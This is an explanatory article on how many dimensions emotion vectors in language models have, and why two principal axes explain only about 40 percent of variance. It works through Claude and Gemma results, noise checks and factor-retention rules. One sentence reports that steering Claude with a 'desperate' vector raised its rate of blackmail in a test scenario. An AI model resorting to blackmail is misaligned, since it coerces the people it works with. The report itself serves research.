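# How many dimensions emotion representations in language models have

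## Emotion vectors and the two axes used to summarise them

A large language model is a program that continues text, a word or a piece of a word at a time. While it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers go along with emotions in the text, such as a character's fear or pride. An *emotion vector* is the pattern for one emotion word. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The two main axes along which the vectors differ roughly match how pleasant an emotion is (*valence*) and how activated or calm it is (*arousal*). Psychologists have described human emotion with the same two axes for half a century. In the model, however, the two axes account for only about 41 percent of the variance among the 171 vectors, which leaves open whether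 emotion in the model is two-dimensional apart from some noise or whether the two axes miss most of its structure.

### Activations and directions

A language model first cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers it computes from then on are its *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has its own running list, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the list. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in. In a notation close to that of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing what happens inside models, one layer does this:

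$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is a token's list as it enters layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention step adds (information from earlier tokens), and $f^{l}$ is what the feed-forward step adds (further processing of that token alone).

In Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers, each activation is a list of 4,608 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so each token at each layer is a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. A *direction* is another list of the same length. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, one scales the direction to length one, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. All layers add to the same stream, so a direction found at one layer lies in a space that the other layers share (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

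### How the vectors are made

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 171 words. Most are ordinary emotion words, such as afraid, grateful, jealous and proud, but some are borderline, such as lazy, safe, stuck and vigilant. They paired each word with 100 everyday premises, such as a traveller's flight being late or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself then wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing, 205,200 in all.

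The prompt required stories to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In a "calm" story about the athlete, a player learns that he is moving from power forward to point guard and runs the new drills without complaint. In the "nervous" stories, people often wipe their palms on their jeans. Without the ban, a vector might record little more than the presence of a particular word. The stories for every emotion also share the same premises, so subjects such as fences and late flights weigh equally in every average and cancel when one average is subtracted from another.

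The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. For each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, on the reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging again over the 1,200 stories for one emotion $e$ gives a mean activation $m_e$. Much of $m_e$ has nothing to do with that emotion, because it reflects what any paragraph of English fiction produces at that layer. So they subtracted the grand mean over all the emotions:

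$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j} m_j$$

Because of this subtraction, the "happy" vector is the difference between happy stories and the average emotional story, not between happiness and no emotion. The subtraction also makes the 171 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions, however many coordinates the model has.

One step remained. Activation along these vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write deliberately flat dialogues, with a prompt that ruled out even pleasantries like "Great question!", and found the axes along which activations on this neutral text vary most, taking enough of them to cover half of its variance. They then removed from each emotion vector whatever part lay along those axes. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who applied a similar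 procedure to two smaller open models, write the removal as

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

where $u_e$ is the vector before cleaning and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the neutral axes, each of length one. If the neutral text varied along a single axis, and that axis happened to be the first coordinate, the formula would set the first coordinate of every emotion vector to zero and leave the rest alone. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold with or without this step. Most of their results come from one layer, about two thirds of the way up the model.

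There is decent evidence that the vectors respond to meaning and not just vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the dose changes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and every other word stays the same, activation along the "terrified" vector rises in the later layers. The vectors also affect behaviour, since adding the "desperate" vector to the activations raises the rate of blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers stress that none of this implies the model feels anything. The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the passage at hand, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story, and do not track a lasting mood of the assistant. So "emotion in the model" here refers only to how the model's activations differ, on average, between stories about different emotions.

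### Principal component analysis

Each of the 171 emotion vectors is a list of thousands of numbers, so nobody can see how they are arranged by reading them. Principal component analysis is the standard way to get a first view. Its use on neural networks goes back at least to 1991, when Elman applied it to the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

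The first principal component, PC1, is the axis along which the vectors have the most variance. Variance here is the average squared distance from the mean, measured along the axis. PC2 is the axis with the most variance among all those perpendicular to PC1. Each later component is chosen the same way, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no variance remains. The variance along a component is its *eigenvalue*, and its *share* of variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

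Suppose a model had only eight emotions and described each with three numbers. The first number is 5 or −5, the second is 4 or −4, and the third is 3 or −3, and each emotion has a different combination of signs. Each coordinate has a mean of zero, so the variances are 25, 16 and 9, which add up to 50. PC1 then accounts for 50 percent of the variance, PC2 for 32 percent and PC3 for 18 percent. A two-dimensional plot of the emotions using PC1 and PC2 keeps 82 percent of the variance.

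The plot shows only four points, because emotions that differ only in the third number, such as (−5, 4, 3) and (−5, 4, −3), land on the same spot. If these two are anger and fear, both unpleasant and activated, the plot doesn't show the difference between them, even though it leaves out only 18 percent of the variance.

In the example, the components line up with the coordinates. In a real model such as Gemma, the axis of greatest spread can combine all 4,608 coordinates, and the calculation is meant to find it. The calculation uses only the numbers in the vectors, without words or human ratings. The axes it returns have no names, and which end is plus and which is minus is arbitrary. Calling PC1 "valence" is therefore a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

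### The results for Claude and Gemma

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component (PC1) carries about 27 percent of the variance and the second (PC2) about 14 percent, according to the figure axes in Sofroniew and colleagues' paper. One caption gives 26 and 15 percent instead, but both pairs sum to 41. PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones, and can be understood as arousal.

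To check the names of the axes, the researchers compared the words' positions with ratings from a 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Of those terms, 45 are also among the 171 words. Across these 45, position on PC1 correlates with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and position on PC2 correlates with rated arousal at 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that pleasantness ratings account for about two thirds of the variation in PC1 position, and arousal ratings for a little under half of the variation in PC2 position.

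The correlation of 0.81 measures how closely PC1 matches human valence ratings, while the 27 percent is the share of the variance among emotion vectors that lies along PC1. Neither figure determines the other. An axis could match human valence ratings perfectly and still account for only 3 percent of the variance, so a high correlation does not make up for a low share.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories might show something similar, and they treat the result as a "sanity check" on the vectors. They place arousal on a mix of PC2 and PC3, in proportions that depend on the layer, so the second axis matches arousal only approximately. They describe the space as a set of clusters of distinct emotion concepts, organised by global factors such as valence and arousal, with further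 content specific to each cluster, so they are not claiming that the space has only two dimensions.

Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, and outsiders cannot read Claude's activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, therefore rebuilt the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. He kept the 171 words, the 100 premises, the prompts, the 50th-token rule and the 50 percent threshold for neutral text. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and took his main results from layer 31 of 46. He checked 300 of the stories by hand, and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. The neutral-text step removed 18 percent of the variance in the raw vectors.

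| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| PC1, share of variance | about 27% | 26.7% |
| PC2, share of variance | about 14% | 13.4% |
| PC1 and PC2 together | about 41% | 40.1% |
| PC1 and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| PC2 and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 rated words, the correlations are imprecise. Hollowell's 95 percent intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both of the Claude values fall inside them, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 may be due to chance. Each axis is also only weakly correlated with the other axis's rating, at −0.13 for PC1 with arousal and −0.02 for PC2 with valence. Hollowell nonetheless does not count arousal as replicated, because it lines up with PC2 only with the full word list and in the later layers.

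The two studies found nearly the same share for the valence axis, 26.7% and about 27%, across two companies and two kinds of training, but their results are not fully independent. Both used the same 171 words and the same premises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sets of stories, so some of the match could come from the word list and from Claude's way of writing about feelings. The valence axis also appears when other models write the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues used two other models as writers and found peak correlations with human valence ratings of 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, while correlations for arousal never exceeded 0.45. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also finds valence and arousal in open models, without using story-based emotion vectors. It seems safe to believe that a valence axis exists, but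 its exact share is less certain.

Hollowell also reports that PC3 accounts for 11.6 percent of the variance in Gemma, only slightly less than the 13.4 percent for PC2. This difference is too small to explain why the second axis is named and plotted but the third is not. The first three components together account for 51.7 percent of the variance, and the other 48.3 percent is spread across as many as 167 further axes.

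### Four questions behind the word "dimensions"

Asked how many dimensions the emotion vectors have, a researcher could reasonably answer any of four different questions.

Two axes carry about 41 percent of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors, and whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. It is low by the standard of *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, which explains the method for genomics and describes two components capturing over 95 percent of the variance as nothing unusual. But it is far above the 1.2 percent that any two axes would carry if the variance were spread evenly over all 170 available axes. That baseline depends on the number of vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses six emotions, so two axes would carry 40 percent even if the variance were evenly spread.

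Another question is how many axes exceed noise. Principal component analysis always returns a first component larger than the later ones, even on random numbers, so the existence of a PC3 or a PC30 is not in itself evidence of structure. The component sizes have to be compared with those from similar data that has no structure. Hollowell (2026) resampled the stories 1,000 times in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, and found that PC1's share in the base 27B model varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The 26.7 percent figure is therefore stable for these words and this way of making stories, but that does not show at which component the noise begins.

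Telling emotions apart can take more axes than capturing most of the variance, as the eight-emotion example shows. Something similar is plausible in Claude. Of the ten clusters that Sofroniew and colleagues found, the two largest hold 41 fearful words and 32 gloomy and ashamed ones, and a third holds 25 angry ones. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so valence and arousal alone separate them badly. The number of axes needed also depends on how fine a distinction one wants. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 would mean the same direction, and few uses would require keeping them apart. Hollowell's follow-up shows directly that the spread of variance and the ability to tell emotions apart can differ in how they change with model size. PC1's share of the variance falls from 31.6 percent in the smallest base model to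 26.7 percent in the largest, yet a simple classifier that picks the right emotion out of 171 for an unseen story does about equally well at every size.

The last question is how many axes affect what the model does. Variance among emotion vectors can't answer this, because it is calculated from averages over stories without changing the model's behaviour. Finding out what an axis does requires an intervention, such as *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with individual emotion vectors. Hollowell's replication did not include any interventions on Gemma, so its variance shares leave the question open. The axes with the most variance may not be the ones that affect behaviour most. For example, if the imaginary model with eight emotions refused requests only when its third number was negative, the axis with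 18 percent of the variance would determine every refusal, but the plot showing the other 82 percent would not reveal this.

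## What a share of explained variance measures

The 40 percent for Gemma is a ratio, and most misreadings of it come from its denominator. For component number $k$,

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{171}\sum_e (v_e\cdot p_k)^2$$

where $v_e$ is the vector for emotion $e$, $p_k$ is the component (a direction of length one) and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. All the eigenvalues together add up to the average squared length of the 171 vectors. So the denominator is the total amount by which the 171 emotion averages differ from their common mean.

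The variance among emotion averages leaves out nearly everything the model does. Averaging removed the differences between stories about the same emotion, and subtracting the grand mean then removed whatever all the stories have in common. Suppose the variance of single stories around their emotion's average is nine times the variance among the averages. Emotion differences along the first two axes would then make up 40 percent of the variance among averages but only 4 percent of the variance among stories.

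The cleaning step also changes the denominator. It removed 18 percent of the variance in Gemma's raw vectors, and if the total includes that variance, the same two axes explain about 33 percent.

### How well two axes reproduce a vector

If the variance were split evenly over the 170 available axes, each component would explain 0.59 percent of it. In Hollowell's figures for Gemma, PC1 explains about 45 times that share, PC2 about 23 times and PC3 about 20 times. Vectors pointing in unrelated directions would produce a much more even split.

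The even split is an easy baseline to beat, though. If we split the 205,200 stories into 171 groups at random, the group averages would differ only slightly, but those differences would still be largest along the directions in which stories vary most. PC1 could then explain a sizable share of a very small total variance. Parallel analysis is a stricter test because it takes its baseline from comparable data without structure.

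The same 40 percent looks much worse as a reconstruction. Replace each emotion vector by its shadow on the plane of PC1 and PC2, meaning the closest point to it on that plane. Principal component analysis picks the plane that makes the average squared error of this replacement as small as possible, which amounts to keeping as much variance as possible (*Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* gives the algebra). If $\theta_e$ is the angle between an emotion vector and its shadow, the share is also an average of squared cosines:

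$$\frac{\sum_e |v_e|^2\cos^2\theta_e}{\sum_e |v_e|^2}=0.401$$

The typical cosine between an emotion vector and its projection onto the plane of PC1 and PC2 is therefore the square root of 0.401, or about 0.63, an angle of 51 degrees. The part of the vector outside the plane is typically 0.77 times as long as the whole vector, so it is longer than the projection. In Gemma, the vectors for "joyful" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.977, so an emotion vector can be far closer to that of a near-synonym than a typical one is to its own projection. Adding PC3 raises the typical cosine to 0.72, and reaching 0.9 would require enough components to explain 81 percent of the variance.

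The share of explained variance gives long vectors more weight. In Gemma, the vectors for playful, kind and hysterical are among the longest, while those for troubled, upset and distressed are among the shortest. The plane may therefore fit vague distress better or worse than the overall share of 0.63.

Hollowell's follow-up on six Gemma 2 models shows the practical effect of the loss. Hollowell fitted a rotation between two models on four fifths of the emotions, used it to predict the vectors of the rest, and ranked the second model's vectors by their distance from each prediction. With full vectors, the median emotion's own counterpart ranked first. When he cut the first model's vectors down to two components, it ranked 17th out of 171, compared with about 86th for guessing.

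### The same percentage in different data

Studies of human emotion often report much higher shares. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* describes each of 75 emotion terms by 66 features and finds eigenvalues of 32.50, 16.80, 4.05, 2.46 and 1.41 for the first five components. The analysis uses correlations, so each feature has a variance of one and the total variance is 66. The first two components therefore explain 75 percent of the variance, nearly twice Gemma's figure. Several choices in the analysis change the percentage by that much, so the difference does not establish that human emotion concepts are closer to two-dimensional than Gemma's.

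The choice of units affects the shares. An analysis of correlations first rescales every variable to the same variance, but an analysis of covariances does not. In the earlier example with eight emotions, the components had shares of 50, 32 and 18 percent. After rescaling, each would have a third. Without rescaling, doubling the third number would raise its variance from 9 to 36 and make it PC1, with 47 percent. *Seven confluence principles* points out that such a change affects an analysis of covariances but not one of correlations.

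Emotion vectors keep the model's own units, and some coordinates are much larger than others. In Gemma 2 9B, a few vary so much that they can dominate a comparison. After subtracting each version's mean activation, Hollowell found a correlation of −0.12 between the base and tuned versions' emotion readings on neutral dialogues. Leaving out 21 of the 3,584 coordinates raised it to 0.96. This shows how much can depend on a few coordinates, although it is a correlation and not a share of variance.

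The same data can also give several correct shares of explained variance, because components and factors account for different variance. Principal components summarise all the variance in the measurements, while factors account only for the part that several measurements share, called the *common* variance. If six questions all depend on a single factor and every pair has a correlation of 0.49, the first component has an eigenvalue of $1+5\times0.49=3.45$, which is 58 percent of the total of 6. The factor accounts for 49 percent of the total variance and 100 percent of the common variance.

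The share also depends on the number of questions. With two questions of this kind, the first component would explain 75 percent of the variance, and with sixty it would explain 50 percent, although a single factor influences the answers in both cases.

Measurement error probably affects the share of explained variance more than anything else in human data. If error made up three quarters of the variance in a single rating, even a perfect set of dimensions could explain only the remaining quarter. Averaging over thirty raters would cut the error variance to a thirtieth and raise that maximum to about 91 percent, without any change in the emotions themselves.

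Real ratings are about this unreliable. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, 72 people imagined themselves in everyday scenarios and rated each on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. The average of the three or four ratings each scenario received had a reliability of only 0.44, so more than half the variance in these averages came from people rating the same scenario differently. But profiles averaged over all the scenarios for an emotion correlated at 0.91 between two random halves of the raters. Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people. Those who differed from others on one half of the scenarios tended to differ in the same way on the other half, with a correlation of 0.66. Averaging removes these differences along with the error.

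Three more studies show how much the designs vary. Han and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, had about a thousand people rate their emotional responses to short texts and videos, and their own experiences during the COVID pandemic. Mohammadi, Van De Ville and Vuilleumier (2023), in *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling*, had 20 people watch film clips and rate specific moments on features such as novelty and pleasantness, and kept each person's ratings separate. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* applies factor analysis to brain scans rather than ratings.

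| Data | What goes into the analysis | Number kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma emotion vectors | 171 emotions, each averaged over 1,200 stories | 2 components | 40% of total |
| Aesthetic emotion terms | 75 terms, each with one profile of 66 features | 2 components | 75% of total |
| Short narratives | responses to about 150 texts on 23 scales | 3 factors | 82% of common |
| Everyday life | over 10,000 personal experiences on 18 scales | 4 factors | 54% of common |
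| Film moments | 2,276 sets of ratings, each from one person, on 32 features | 6 factors | 48% of total |
| Brain scans | activity for 18 emotions | 5 factors | 40% of signal variance |

Han and Adolphs find valence and arousal in both of their rows, but the share of variance explained drops from 82 percent to 54 percent for everyday experiences, even with an extra factor. Only the person who had an everyday experience can rate it, so that person's quirks can't be averaged out across raters. This may explain part of the drop, but the scales and the situations differ too. In the film study, pleasantness accounts for 21.6 percent and arousal for 7.6 percent. Their total of about 29 percent is less than the share explained by the first two axes in Gemma. Five factors in the brain scans explain 40.1 percent, the same as two in Gemma to the first decimal, but the match isn't meaningful because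 the number of factors and the kind of measurement differ.

None of these numbers is a threshold that a language model should be expected to reach. A fair comparison needs the same word list, the same kind of averaging and the same cleaning, so Gemma's 40 percent can be usefully compared with Claude's 41 percent but not with a questionnaire's 75 percent.

### Whether the rest is noise

Two axes leave 60 percent of the variance in Gemma's vectors unexplained, and treating that remainder as noise doesn't fit the evidence. In questionnaire data, a large remainder often is noise, because people misread questions and tick boxes carelessly.

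Each emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging divides the variance of random differences between stories by 1,200. For such differences to make up 60 percent of the variance among the averages, the variance of single stories around their emotion's average would have to be 720 times the variance among the averages. This is possible, because stories differ in many ways that have nothing to do with emotion, and it can be checked.

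One check is the resampling mentioned earlier. For each emotion, Hollowell drew 1,200 stories with replacement from that emotion's 1,200, so some stories appeared more than once and others not at all, then recomputed all the vectors. PC1's share moved by only about 0.09 percentage points.

PC1's steady share is weaker evidence on its own than it looks, because noise spread thinly over thousands of coordinates adds up to nearly the same total every time. The share could therefore hold steady even if much of the total variance were noise. The table of cosines between all pairs of emotions is a stricter test. In every model, 95 percent of the pairs of resampled tables agreed at 0.9976 or higher, where 1 means identical. If noise made up around 60 percent of the total variance, the table would have changed visibly between resamples unless the noise was spread almost evenly over thousands of directions.

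Comparing emotion vectors computed from separate halves of the stories can show how much of the remaining variance is noise. If the 40 percent in the plane of the first two axes were real and the other 60 percent were noise, halving the number of stories would double the noise from 0.6 to 1.2 and leave the real part at 0.4. Two copies of an emotion vector from separate halves should then have a cosine of about $0.4/(0.4+1.2)=0.25$. Hollowell made this comparison in all six models and found median cosines between 0.944 and 0.956. He compared the halves through a rotation fitted on other emotions, which would tend to lower the match. If the true cosine is about 0.95, noise accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in a half-sample vector and 2 or 3 percent in the full one, which is roughly a twentieth of the variance outside the first two axes.

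The remaining variance also contains information about which emotion is which. When Hollowell removed the plane of PC1 and PC2 from both models' representations and repeated the matching between them, 96.5 percent of the held-out emotions were still closest to their own counterparts. Both models were given the same stories, so chance features of those stories could have improved the match, but the split-half result makes them an unlikely explanation for most of it.

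All this applies to the remainder as a whole, but not necessarily to each of the 168 components after PC2. The cosine table reveals little about the small components, because each component affects the table roughly in proportion to the square of its share of the variance. PC1 affects it about 70,000 times as much as a component with a 0.1 percent share. A hundred components of that size would hold a tenth of all the variance, yet one could scramble them all and still get a table that agreed at 0.99 or better.

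Small components also tend to have similar eigenvalues, which makes the individual axes unstable even when the space they span is stable. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, any rotation of the two axes within their plane fits the data equally well. If they are nearly equal, a new set of stories can produce a PC40 and PC41 that are blends of the old ones, so naming PC40 would require evidence about that component in particular.

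A bigger worry is that stable structure need not be about emotion. Averaging removes random variation between stories but keeps any pattern they share. If Claude nearly always has nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, the "nervous" vector will include something about palms and jeans, and adding 1,200 more stories by Claude will only make the estimate of that component more precise. The brain-scan study had the same problem. All five of its factors passed parallel analysis, but one tracked the length of the word on the screen, a real and repeatable pattern in the brain activity that had nothing to do with emotion.

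Much of the structure in Gemma's vectors seems to come from the vocabulary of the stories. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the model's embedding table, the fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. PC1 and PC2 explained 23.1 and 14.5 percent of the variance, not far from the 26.7 and 13.4 percent at layer 31, and the two cosine tables agreed at 0.882. In another test, he built one set of vectors from stories on 50 of the premises and a second set from stories on the other 50. Matching between models then picked the right emotion 87 to 92 percent of the time. A simple comparison of which words the stories used, with no language model involved, was right 88 percent of the time.

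Stories about grief contain words about loss because grief is about loss, so a grief vector that reflects those words isn't necessarily picking up an artefact. But because Claude wrote all the stories, we can't tell from them which words are typical of grief and which are typical of how Claude writes about it.

Hollowell tested the vectors on text from outside the story collection, using the 723 documents that activated them most strongly. When two vectors had a high cosine similarity, their activations tended to rise and fall together from token to token, and the correlation between the two sets of pairwise similarities was 0.907. But two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will have similar activations on almost any text, whatever they represent. If the "nervous" and "anxious" vectors both partly represented a writer's habit of mentioning palms and jeans, their activations would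 still rise and fall together. Separating such habits from emotion requires stories by other writers.

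## Rules for deciding how many factors to keep

A share of variance has no natural cutoff, so it can't settle how many axes to keep. Psychologists had already met this problem with questionnaires, because a 50-item questionnaire always yields 50 components, and they have proposed many rules for where to stop. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), an introduction to measurement in software engineering, describes a data set for which one common rule gives 5 factors and another gives 21. The rules can disagree this much partly because some work poorly and partly because they rest on different ideas of what the number is for.

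### The common factor model

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that students who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he explained the pattern by a single unobserved ability. Later psychologists allowed several such factors. Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, writes person $i$'s score on item $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\eta_{ik}\lambda_{jk}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

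Here $\eta_{ik}$ is the person's level on factor $k$, $\lambda_{jk}$ is the item's *loading* on that factor (how strongly the factor affects the item), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything that affects this item but none of the others. If the factors are uncorrelated and all scores have a variance of one, the correlation matrix is

$$R=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi$$

where $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $\Psi$ has the items' unique variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The factors therefore have to account for every correlation between two different items. In the earlier example of six questions that all correlate at 0.49, one factor with loadings of 0.7 does this exactly, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Each question keeps a unique variance of 0.51.

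Principal component analysis has no term for unique variance, $\Psi$. It returns components for any data, whereas the factor model is a hypothesis about where the correlations come from, and it can be false. Because the first component of the six questions includes some of their unique variance, it implies a correlation of 0.575 between every pair, which is too high. According to a textbook that Dobriban quotes, describing data well usually takes more components than factors. Even so, the oldest rules for choosing the number of factors use the eigenvalues of principal components.

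### Rules based on eigenvalues

Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. It applies to correlation matrices, in which every item has a variance of 1, so it drops components that carry no more variance than a single item. With an infinitely large sample, unrelated items would give eigenvalues of exactly 1, so any higher eigenvalue would reflect a real correlation.

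In a finite sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below. In a simulation in the University of Geneva's *How many components in PCA?* (2024), the largest eigenvalue averaged 1.90 in random data for 100 people and 20 items. Depending on the sample size and number of items, an average of 2 to 24 components had eigenvalues above 1. Kaiser's rule would have kept all of them, even though the data had no structure.

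In Cattell's scree test (1966), the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for an "elbow" where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. The method assumes that eigenvalues from noise decline gradually and that those from real factors are clearly larger. Some plots have no elbow and others have two or three, so researchers can choose different numbers of components from the same plot.

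Horn's parallel analysis (1965) replaces Kaiser's threshold with the eigenvalues that noise produces in a sample of the same size. The researcher generates random, uncorrelated data for the same number of people and items, computes the eigenvalues, repeats this many times and averages the results. The researcher then compares the first real eigenvalue with the average first noise eigenvalue, the second with the second, and so on, and keeps factors until a real eigenvalue is no longer larger than its noise counterpart. Many researchers now use the 95th percentile of the noise eigenvalues instead of the average, which makes the test stricter.

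Suppose 100 people answer 20 items, and the five largest eigenvalues are the ones below. The other fifteen are all under 1.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Above 1 (Kaiser) | Above 1.90 (largest noise eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.50 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.35 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1.15 | yes | no |
| 5 | 1.05 | yes | no |

Kaiser's rule keeps five components and parallel analysis keeps two. A scree plot would also suggest two, because the eigenvalues fall by 2.10 and 1.15 over the first two steps and then by only 0.20 and 0.10. For parallel analysis, the table uses a threshold of 1.90 for every component, as some versions of the method do. Horn's version would use a lower threshold for the third component, roughly 1.5 to 1.6, but its eigenvalue of 1.35 is below that too.

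The two components that pass explain only 35.5 percent of the total variance. The retained components can therefore explain a low share of the variance even when they include everything that stands out from noise in a sample of this size.

In *Remarks on Parallel Analysis* (1992), Buja and Eyuboglu proposed the permutation form of parallel analysis, which creates comparison data by shuffling the real answers to each item among the people, separately for each item. This preserves each item's distribution but removes any links between a person's answers to different items. Buja and Eyuboglu found surprisingly little difference between using shuffled data and using data drawn from a normal distribution.

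Researchers used parallel analysis for decades because it worked in tests, but they had no proof of why it worked until Dobriban published one in 2019. Shuffling the data leaves pure noise statistically unchanged, but it breaks up the pattern that a factor creates across items and spreads it over many directions. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data is then close to the largest that noise alone would give. The proof assumes that there are many items and that each factor affects more than a few of them. In a simulation with 300 items, a factor that affected six of them was enough. If a factor affects only one item, shuffling that item changes nothing, and the method can't separate the factor from noise.

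Parallel analysis can also keep a component that isn't there. The Geneva guide applies it to random data for 50 people and 20 variables, where the correct number of components is zero. Parallel analysis keeps one, even with the 95th percentile as the cutoff. Kaiser's rule or the elbow would do worse, keeping between three and eight.

### Velicer's partial correlation test

Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, looked at what remains after removing components. If $a_{ik}$ is item $i$'s loading on component $k$, removing the first $m$ components leaves

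$$c_{ij}=r_{ij}-\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_{ik}a_{jk}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the original correlation. Dividing by the items' remaining standard deviations gives partial correlations, and the test averages their squares over all pairs of the $p$ items:

$$\text{MAP}_m=\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_{ii}\,c_{jj}}}\right)^2$$

The researcher keeps the number of components that makes this average smallest, which gives the test its name, minimum average partial (MAP).

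The six questions show why the average falls and then rises. With no components removed, it is 0.49 squared, or 0.24. Removing the first component leaves every pair with a partial correlation of −0.2, so the average drops to 0.04. The remaining eigenvalues are all equal, so any axis among them can serve as the second component. One such axis contrasts the first two questions. Removing it takes away much of what was unique to each of them and leaves their remainders perfectly correlated, which raises the average to 0.14. The minimum is at one component, which matches the single factor behind the data.

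MAP favours components that many items share and stops when a component mostly describes one or two items. A real factor may have only two or three items to represent it, so MAP tends to keep too few factors when there are few items per factor.

### Fit indices and new samples

Other rules involve fitting the factor model itself with one factor, then two, and so on, and comparing the results. The simplest uses a likelihood-ratio test of whether $m$ factors reproduce the correlations exactly, apart from sampling error. With enough people, however, this test rejects any small number of factors, because no simple model is exactly right.

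Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, compare four less strict criteria. Two are based on the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which estimates the misfit in the whole population per degree of freedom:

$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{F}{df}-\frac{1}{N-1},\,0\right)}$$

$F$ measures the misfit in the sample, $df$ is the number of degrees of freedom and $N$ is the number of people. One criterion is to keep the smallest number of factors that gives an RMSEA below 0.05. The other is to keep the smallest number for which the lower end of the RMSEA's 90 percent confidence interval is below 0.05.

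The other two are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from −2 times the log-likelihood, where lower is better, and add a penalty for each free parameter. The penalty is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of $N$ for BIC.

Preacher and colleagues applied all four rules to a 1969 questionnaire on personal values, with 30 items written to measure three values: academic achievement, social love and independence. They fitted models with two to ten factors to the answers of 212 high school students. BIC gave three factors, RMSEA five and AIC eight. The lower end of the RMSEA interval was 0.051 with three factors and 0.044 with four. A strict reading therefore gives four factors, but Preacher and colleagues treat the result as support for three.

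The fourth factor was worth adding by AIC but not by BIC. It added 27 free parameters and lowered the −2 log-likelihood by 96. That reduction is larger than AIC's penalty of 54 for the extra parameters but smaller than BIC's penalty of about 145 at this sample size.

A more direct check is how well each model predicts new people's answers. Preacher and colleagues fixed every loading and variance at the values from the first 212 students and computed the log-likelihood of another 213 students' answers. The model with seven factors predicted best, close to the eight factors that AIC favors. But going from two factors to three raised the log-likelihood by 162, while going from three to seven added only 21.

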